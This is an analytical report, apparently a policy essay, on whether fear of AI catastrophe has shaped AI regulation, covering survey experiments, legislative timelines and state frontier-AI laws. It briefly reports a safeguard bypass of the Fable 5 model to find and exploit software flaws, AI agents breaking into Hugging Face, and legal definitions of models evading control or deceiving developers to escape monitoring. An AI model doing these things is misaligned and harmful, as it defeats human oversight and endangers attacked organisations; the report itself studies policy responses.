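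The link between perceived risk and general support for regulation is also modest, with a correlation of 0.11 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). After adjusting for country, age, education and several attitudes, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as a risk scored about 0.6 points higher on the seven-point scale than those who saw it as an opportunity. The most educated people outscored the least educated by about the same amount, so fear is one influence among several.

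In the same analysis, trust in technology firms had no significant relationship with support for regulation once the other factors were taken into account. This counts somewhat against the explanation that fearful people want rules because they distrust the companies, since people who trust the companies should then have supported regulation less.

The preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among participants with high incomes, university-level education and professional or managerial jobs than among those with none of these advantages. National legislators mostly come from the first group, so they may underestimate how much their voters care about safety.

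Of the three subjects, warfare came closest to the fears discussed here, though the match is loose. The text on warfare mentioned missile systems that operate with little or no human oversight and concerns about arms races. The preference for safety was 13.7 points for warfare and about 12 points each for the workplace and policing. People seem to apply much the same general preference whatever the danger.

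### Whether alarming headlines change beliefs

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a common complaint that talk of human extinction draws attention away from present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly American and some British, and randomly assigned which message each person received.

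Participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in topic and not in writing quality.

Headlines about extinction made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause such a disaster. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31, but this was no longer significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, some will appear true by chance.

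Reading about extinction did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about it rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This may be a sign of distraction, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction, and it disappeared in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

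The distraction complaint therefore seems wrong about newspaper readers, but it may still apply to governments, because a committee can't draft two bills at once as easily as a voter can worry about two things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show how such stories affect funding and regulators' attention.

The experiments show that five headlines can slightly increase fear, but not whether fear produces demand for rules. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people about a petition for responsible AI development and, in the second experiment, about AI policies, but the main text of their article does not report the results.

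### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Nate Soares and Greg Kestin, studies a longer and more personal appeal than a few headlines. In March 2026 Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. The paper compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 people in the audience gave before and after the event.

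The average estimate of the chance that AI would destroy or permanently disempower humanity, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved into the next one. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

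There was no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the arguments. People who have just spent an hour listening to a speaker may give the answer he would like, even anonymously. Forty people answered only the first survey, possibly because they found him unconvincing. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of a real change of mind, but social pressure could also make people feel more confident.

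The survey had no question about regulation. The closest question was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% agreed, so that share could not rise much. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

An earlier study of the American and Dutch public, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, has the same weakness because everyone received the same material. Researchers can fix this and keep the before-and-after comparison by randomly assigning what people read. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants answered questions before and after reading one of five randomly assigned packets, including a "Doomsday" packet about severe, large-scale risks. Comparing the groups cancels out anything that affects them all equally, such as answering the same questions twice.

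### Fear, hope and support for an AI regulator

A master's student at the University of Oxford ran the most direct test of whether frightening messages affect demand for rules. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article about catastrophic risks from AI. One article covered only the dangers, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

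The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, and the hopeful article raised it the least. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% gave AI the highest possible risk rating, compared with 2% of the control group.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The frightening article did not produce the most support, as it should have if support simply followed fear. The hopeful one had the highest average, though the differences between the three were too small to distinguish from chance.

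The student suggests that fear increases support for regulation, but that people also need to believe regulation will work. In the experiment, people who felt more afraid were more supportive of an agency, and so were people who thought it would be effective. The hopeful article did more to persuade readers that an agency would be effective, which may have made up for its weaker effect on fear. This explanation is plausible but less secure than the main result, because the experiment randomized only which article people read, not how they felt about it.

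Fear mattered more for a stricter measure, a six-month pause in some AI development. The frightening article produced the most support for a pause, and readers who felt hopeful were less likely to want one. People might want a pause if they see no other way to be safe, while an agency appeals to people who think the danger is manageable. Campaigners for a regulator may therefore need a different message from campaigners for a halt.

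This student project deserves less weight than a published study. The author tested many outcomes without firm predictions, and she wrote only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Each article also described both misuse by bad actors and AI escaping human control, so the experiment cannot show which danger persuaded people. Still, it gives some causal evidence that reading about catastrophic risk increases support for rules, and suggests that making the message more frightening adds little.

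### What people say would make them act

Expressing support on a questionnaire takes little effort, so campaigners want to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans about this in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

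Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from calling every message important. A message's score rises when people pick it as the most compelling and falls when they pick it as the least.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Existential risk ranked last of the six themes overall and last or second-last in most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

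These scores only compare the messages with one another. The study had no control group and didn't measure what participants did afterward, so the scores can't show whether any message moved people to act. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can also greatly lower a theme's score. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a single message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely thought of political action as the answer, since many saw retraining as their own responsibility. Messages about jobs, the top-scoring theme, may therefore be better at worrying people than at getting them to write to Congress.

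Trippenbach and colleagues are open about wanting to mobilise the public. Most of them work for the Seismic Foundation or other organisations with an interest in how people talk about AI. However, their result is not obviously convenient for them, because they found that existential risk, their own main concern, persuades people least.

### Why belief and action come apart

Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about extinction make people take extinction more seriously, while Trippenbach and colleagues found that such stories are the worst at motivating action. Both findings can be right, because a person may move up a quarter of a point on a five-point scale and still think the danger is remote. People may also accept that a danger exists but doubt that a petition would help. In the Oxford experiment, the frightening and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say that they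 would read more or talk to others about AI risks.

Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their own experience. They acknowledge that they have not tested these ideas on AI. A simpler explanation is that people care more about harms they consider likely, and participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments considered immediate harms more likely.

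Describing specific victims may make messages about AI risk more effective. *if trying to communicate about ai risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about harm from AI. All the stories increased concern, but those about identifiable individuals did so more than those based on statistics. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news spread that a teenager had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. The 2023 statement on extinction risk had produced no comparable rise. Search data cannot show why people searched, but they record behaviour outside a survey.

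These findings fit poorly with the prediction from Paul Slovic's work that people will want the strictest rules against the most dreaded and unfamiliar dangers. Dread may still affect how strict a rule people want when asked, but it does not seem to be enough to make them ask for one unprompted.

The message test took place nine months before the Hugging Face break-in, when campaigners had no well-known real case of AI agents attacking an outside organisation. Messages about loss of control might score better now, because an AI system that breaks into a named company is easier to imagine than one that ends the human race. Researchers could check this cheaply by repeating the test with a message about the break-in.

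### Arguments about a race with China

All this evidence concerns AI's dangers in general or loss of control in particular. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, come closest to testing fear of a foreign rival. They told all their American participants that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some participants then read one of three further texts. The first quoted a national security official and argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. The second quoted Elon Musk warning that the race could lead to catastrophic war. The third attributed the same warning to Stephen Hawking and included an appeal to use AI for the good of all people.

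Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. The argument for staying ahead had little effect. Only the text with Musk's warning clearly changed opinion, lowering agreement with more military AI investment by 27%.

That does not prove that fear of China has no effect, because everyone, including the control group, had already read that China was spending billions on AI for weapons, surveillance and cyber operations. The argument for staying ahead therefore added less new information. The difference between the Musk and Hawking texts is also hard to explain, since both warned of catastrophic war. It could be due to the speaker, the wording or chance, so this single result from before ChatGPT existed supports only tentative conclusions.

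The outcomes were also mostly about foreign policy. The statement on cooperation mentioned common safety standards as one example, but participants had no way to say whether they wanted rules for American developers. Of those who favoured cooperation, 29% also favoured more military investment, so fear of a rival evidently does not push everyone in one direction.

None of these experiments tests whether fear of misuse by a hostile state increases support for domestic regulation. The messages about weapons of mass destruction in the 2025 test come close, but a terrorist or a lone criminal could also use such weapons. A suitable experiment would describe the same cyberattack to everyone but randomly vary whether the attackers were Chinese spies, ordinary criminals or AI agents acting without orders. Researchers could then ask about security standards for model weights, checks on customers and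 export controls. Any difference in the answers would come from the attacker's identity, whose effect polls have not isolated.

### Whether the effects last

None of these studies followed up with the same people weeks later. The Harvard audience answered both surveys on the same evening. Hoes and Gilardi repeated their experiment over several months, but with new participants each time, so they learned that the effect could recur but not how long it lasted in any one person.

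Research on other subjects gives some reason to think such effects can persist. Zhang and Dafoe suggest trying longer messages and cite work by Alexander Coppock and colleagues, who found that newspaper opinion articles had long-lasting effects on readers' views. But outside an experiment, someone who reads an alarming article about AI will soon see a reassuring one or an advertisement for a chatbot. A change of opinion that fades within a week would also be gone before Congress passed a bill, which can take months or years.

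## When rules were made, and what came before them

Survey experiments show that alarming messages can raise support for rules, but only dates and documents can show whether lawmakers acted on the alarm. For each rule, it helps to know whether the concern came first, whether the people who made the rule cited it, and whether they were already working on the rule. The order of events is weak evidence by itself, because prominent people have warned about AI so often since early 2023 that almost any law passed since then will have closely followed a warning.

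### Warnings, a summit and an executive order

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Eight days later, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

Fear explains the timing of this summit fairly well. Sunak's government had published a white paper in March that proposed no new AI legislation for the time being, and had announced no plans for a summit. In a speech shortly before the event, Sunak quoted the experts' statement and said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier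 AI. Governments could agree on the declaration within five months partly because it imposed no legal duties.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the summit. Bruce Reed, then his deputy chief of staff, told a reporter that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and had found more to worry about. This is rare evidence of a president's own fear, but the White House was already drafting the order when the film came out in July 2023.

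Some of the order's contents were older still. The White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and long parts of the order dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers. The warnings of 2023 better explain why the order required developers to report the training and safety tests of very large models. Biden could impose this requirement without Congress by using the Defense Production Act of 1950.

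Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal it, saying it hindered innovation, and Trump had then won the election. Judging by AI Impacts' survey from the month before the revocation, researchers had not become less worried.

### California's veto and its second attempt

California State Senator Scott Wiener published an outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023 and introduced the full version, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024. The bill was meant to prevent catastrophic harm from models more capable than any that existed at the time. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed the 2023 statement, supported it. Wiener borrowed heavily from Biden's order and argued that California had to act because Congress had not.

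The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. But he accepted the fear behind it, writing in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur".

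Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. No AI disaster had happened in between, and Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 espionage campaign only after the signing, in November 2025. Wiener had dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, along with other provisions that companies had fought. He had also followed the advice of an expert group that Newsom set up after the veto. Fear of catastrophe helps explain why Wiener kept writing bills, but not why Newsom vetoed one and signed the other.

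A federal ban on state AI rules might have prevented California from enacting SB 53 in autumn 2025. Congress had been considering a ten-year ban as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 that July to remove it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The date a law was signed can be misleading about what prompted it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, a month after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign. But the legislature had passed the bill in June, so the campaign cannot have been the reason it was written.

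### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft based duties on what an AI system was for, such as screening job applicants or controlling machinery. General-purpose models have no single use, so the draft left unclear what their developers would have to do.

The member governments noticed the gap before ChatGPT was released. In November 2021 a compromise text from Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, would have exempted general-purpose AI from most duties. France proposed some duties for it in May 2022. The Council adopted its position, which included such duties, on 6 December 2022. ChatGPT had been released six days earlier, too recently to have prompted the rules.

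The 2023 alarm over AI came while the European Parliament was still deciding its position on the AI Act. In April, a dozen of its members, including the two leading work on the Act, answered the Future of Life Institute's letter with their own. They shared some of the institute's concerns and promised rules for very powerful AI. In June, the Parliament voted for specific duties on developers of what it called foundation models.

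Governments then nearly removed the binding duties for general-purpose models from the EU's draft AI Act. In November 2023, weeks after signing the Bletchley Declaration, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead. On 8 December, negotiators agreed on binding duties, with stricter ones for the most powerful models. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

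The warnings probably made these rules stricter and more focused on very large risks, since the earlier drafts had no separate category for the most powerful models. But Europe, unlike the United States, already had a bill on its way to adoption, and that bill would probably have included some rules on general-purpose AI even without the warnings.

### A voluntary order in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release and asks agencies to develop classified tests of those models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, says in its opening lines that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

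Fear of cyberattacks nevertheless seems to have been one reason for the order. A summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warns that advanced models can find unknown flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with minimal human input. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) quotes another of the order's aims, to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". Anthropic, which was consulted, says it began working with officials on this approach in about late April. In the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the institute's simulated attack on a company network.

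The final text took longer to negotiate than its date suggests. Pompilio (2026) points out in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that it is nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May. One of the few changes was to how long the government could examine a model before its developer gave it to other trusted partners. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Officials' fears are unlikely to have eased that much in under two weeks, so bargaining explains this change better than fear does.

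Outsiders still know little about how the reviews work. In August the White House shared an outline of its review process with a few companies but did not publish it. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that more than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked for its release.

### Why the government restricted Claude Fable 5

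On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, ten days after signing the voluntary order, the administration took the far harsher step of ordering Anthropic, through the Commerce Department, to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

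Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration justified the restrictions on national security grounds, fearing that hostile actors could bypass the model's guardrails.

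The company and the administration therefore gave the same basic reason, a fear of misuse. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, quotes the company's complaint that the government's letter did not explain the concern in detail and that officials had described the bypass only verbally. The ban on foreigners fits the fear of hostile foreign use, but export controls always restrict foreigners, so officials may simply have used the power they had.

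A dispute between the administration and Anthropic could also have played a part. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Politico, as cited by Bove. However, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. That makes it less likely that the dispute was the only reason.

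The danger may have been small. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. The company wanted its product back on sale, but it also reports that government researchers who tested the safeguards considered them extremely strong. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

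Of the American measures discussed here, this order has the clearest link between fear and timing. Officials acted three days after the model's release and cited the danger, and no earlier draft of the order is known. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

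It also fits securitization theory's prediction that leaders who declare a threat will turn to exceptional powers before ordinary legislation. But *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes members of both parties demanding to know the legal basis for the order, and a legal technology firm suing over it. The Commerce Department kept "the right to reevaluate" its decision to lift the controls.

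### What was already under way before the Hugging Face break-in

Several rules that seem to respond to the Hugging Face break-in were already in progress when Hugging Face announced it on 16 July and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

The Illinois legislature completed work on SB 315, a safety bill for the largest AI developers, by 29 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face's announcement. The sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, told Illinois Senate Democrats that she wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for leaving the matter to the states, according to the Daily Herald.

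The bill also drew heavily on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, although Illinois went further by requiring independent audits. A state needs much less pressure to legislate when it can adapt another state's law.

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Trahan called AI's threats to national security, safety and the workforce "here and growing by the day". The draft's definition of catastrophic risk included harmful actions by a model without meaningful human oversight, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), so the sponsors had considered something like the Hugging Face break-in six weeks before anyone outside the companies heard of it.

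Its main safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. But the bill came from the earlier draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported at the time in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

The sponsors had a procedural reason for splitting the draft. Saxena explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. When Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, he mentioned catastrophic risk, clear rules for developers and American leadership in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The break-in may have encouraged him to file the bill that week, but it happened too late to have inspired most of the text.

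California followed the same pattern. On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813, on independent assessments of AI models, and AB 1405, on the registration of AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both bills in February 2025. The break-in may have helped them through the final stage, though Newsom had signed SB 53 the year before without any such event.

These cases support John Kingdon's view that laws passed after an incident consist mostly of older proposals. The break-in had a more visible effect on oversight. LaCasse reports that in September Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's response. Thomas Birkland's work on focusing events predicts this kind of inquiry into a specific failure.

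### A resignation and talks in the Senate

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September seemed to have a quicker effect than the break-in. On 10 September, unnamed people with knowledge of the talks told Semafor that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on an AI safety bill, in large part because of Coxon's warning. According to LaCasse's summary, they thought the bill could appear the following week and was the only realistic chance of a safety law before the November elections.

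Five days later, aides said in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that the bill built on similar legislation Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. Both accounts can be true, since the senators may well have revived an old bill because of a new alarm. But people promoting a bill also have a reason to connect it to the week's biggest story, and nobody outside the talks can check what the senators would have done without that alarm.

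The momentum did not last. By 15 September the senators had still not released the text, and Thune, the majority leader, said he would see "if it gets any traction". His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. Several Republican senators said AI regulation had barely come up at their weekly policy lunch a week after Coxon's warning.

Senator John Kennedy proposed a much narrower bill that would require companies to keep a "kill switch" for their own models. He planned to ask the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which lets a bill skip the usual steps if no senator objects. According to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, he considered any broader AI bill "impossible" before the elections and unlikely in the weeks after them.

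By 28 September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was about electricity costs, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called even that "relatively toothless". Concern about electricity bills had little to do with rogue agents or foreign spies, but it had got further in Congress than Coxon's warning.

### The White House accord

Trump responded to the warnings with a voluntary accord, which he signed with six company leaders on 29 September. It is hard to attribute this to fear, because two weeks earlier he had called the issue a "hoax" and posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 15 September the House speaker, Mike Johnson, who also thought the warnings overstated, said that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House.

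The accord came about three weeks after Coxon resigned, which suggests that other people's alarm had made it awkward for the White House to do nothing. The companies' leaders had also asked for slower development and more outside scrutiny, so Trump gave up little by having them agree to scrutinise themselves. The accord also built on the June order, which had made voluntary cooperation the administration's policy.

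| Warning or event | Rule or other response | Interval | Already under way? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT released, 30 Nov 2022 | EU deal on general-purpose models, 8 Dec 2023 | 12 months | Yes, since 2021 | Binding |
| Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | Executive Order 14110, 30 Oct 2023 | 5 months | Partly | Partly binding, revoked Jan 2025 |
| Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, 1 Nov 2023 | 5 months | No known plan | Not binding |
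| Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | California SB 1047 introduced, 7 Feb 2024 | 8 months | No known plan | Vetoed Sept 2024 |
| SB 1047 vetoed, 29 Sept 2024 | California SB 53 signed, 29 Sept 2025 | 12 months | Yes, as a successor to SB 1047 | Binding |
| GTG-1002 disclosed, Nov 2025 | New York RAISE Act signed, Dec 2025 | 1 month | Yes, passed in June | Binding |
| Mythos Preview test results, Apr 2026 | Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | Under 2 months | Unclear | Voluntary for developers |
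| Fable 5 released, 9 June 2026 | Export controls on it, 12 June 2026 | 3 days | No known plan | Binding, lifted after 18 days |
| Hugging Face announcement, 16 July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 signed, 6 July 2026 | 10 days earlier | Yes | Binding |
| Hugging Face announcement, 16 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act introduced, 23 July 2026 | 7 days | Yes, in a draft of 4 June | Not passed |
| Hugging Face announcement, 16 July 2026 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 signed, 9 Sept 2026 | 8 weeks | Yes, since Feb 2025 | Binding |
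| Coxon's resignation, early Sept 2026 | White House accord, 29 Sept 2026 | About 3 weeks | Unclear | Voluntary |

Most of the shortest intervals preceded steps that needed no legislative vote. A president or minister can act within days or months, while a legislature can move that fast only on a bill it already has. The length of an interval therefore reflects who acted as much as how frightened they were.

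### Why concern produced no binding federal law

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a binding law on the safety of frontier models. Voters broadly supported such rules but rarely ranked AI among their top issues, so congressional leaders could refuse to hold a vote with little political risk.

Republican leaders controlled which bills reached the floor in both chambers. Johnson argued that companies could regulate themselves and that halting development would lose America's "edge to China". Trump could also veto any bill that passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, far more support than any AI safety bill had.

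Supporters of federal rules disagreed over whether those rules should pre-empt state laws. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would block state laws on how companies develop AI models for three years. Labour unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress had already failed twice to override state laws, first in the budget bill and then in a defence bill.

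More fear does not necessarily make this compromise easier. A legislator who is very worried about AI may be unwilling to trade a strong state law for a weaker federal one. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes pre-emption for this reason. But many Republicans and companies want a federal bill largely because it would replace state laws.

Congress moves slowly even when its members broadly agree. Eleven bills based on the Obernolte–Trahan draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. He called the process "frustratingly slow". In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote by refusing to end debate.

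California, New York and Illinois passed AI safety laws while Congress passed none, although people across the country had heard the same warnings. The state legislatures have no equivalent of the U.S. Senate's 60-vote rule, and Democrats controlled the legislature and governor's office in all three states. Legislative rules and party control probably explain more of the difference than fear does.

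Finally, officials had other ways to respond, especially to the fear of hostile foreign use, because Congress had given the president broad powers over exports long before the current alarm about AI. The Commerce Department used them in October 2022 to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, citing military uses, and again in June 2026 to restrict Fable 5. No similar power lets the president order an American developer to contain its own agents better. Biden's reporting duty came closest, but it only required companies to tell the government what they were doing.

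This difference may explain why the fear of foreign use has produced binding federal rules while the fear of loss of control has mostly produced promises. It does not mean officials consider foreign use the greater danger. The difference also makes the federal response fragile, because a president can end such measures as quickly as they began, and Biden's order lasted less than 15 months.

### Prospects under the new Congress

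Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee when Democrats take control in January 2027. She wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. Without waiting for a law, some Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review.

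The change of control removes one obstacle, but Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump will keep his veto until January 2029. Democrats also disagree among themselves about whether to license developers, make them liable for harm or tax them. The National Law Review predicts that hearings will come first and that the most likely subjects for new laws are children's online safety and chip export controls. It also suggests that a comprehensive law may not pass without a major AI incident.

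Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, is more hopeful. She told AP she sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress", because the public is paying more attention and state laws are putting pressure on federal lawmakers. Companies that dislike following several state laws may accept a federal one, but Democrats with strong state laws already in force have less reason to trade them away.

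Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. If another serious incident happens in 2027, Congress could pass a bill within weeks of its introduction, even though most of the text would date from June 2026.

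## How the two fears are written into legal duties

In the United States, the binding duties on AI companies come from two separate bodies of rules. State laws on frontier developers deal mainly with loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, while federal export rules deal with foreign governments. Several bills in Congress would address more of both fears, but none is law.

### Three state laws with one definition of catastrophe

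California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are all law, but only SB 53 is in force so far. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

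The legislature's findings at the start of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), name both fears. They cite concern about catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The legal definition that follows is narrower. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

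- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The weapons clause addresses the fear of misuse, and the clause on evading control addresses the fear of loss of control. The cyberattack clause applies only when nobody meaningfully supervises the model, so it covers less hostile hacking than it seems to. The operators in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign chose the targets and approved the break-ins, so their campaign would probably fall outside the definition even if it had done more than $1 billion in damage.

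The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this definition almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a shared "core regulatory template". Because the later drafters borrowed so much, the similar wording of the three laws doesn't show that the three legislatures arrived at the same fears independently.

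Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which the three laws also define alike. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. Deception is the only trigger that requires no harm. It counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model, these laws would therefore not require the developer to report it unless the theft led to death or injury.

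The laws differ more in their deadlines and penalties. Those in the table come from the laws' texts and from two law firms' summaries, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, some duties in 2028 |
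| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

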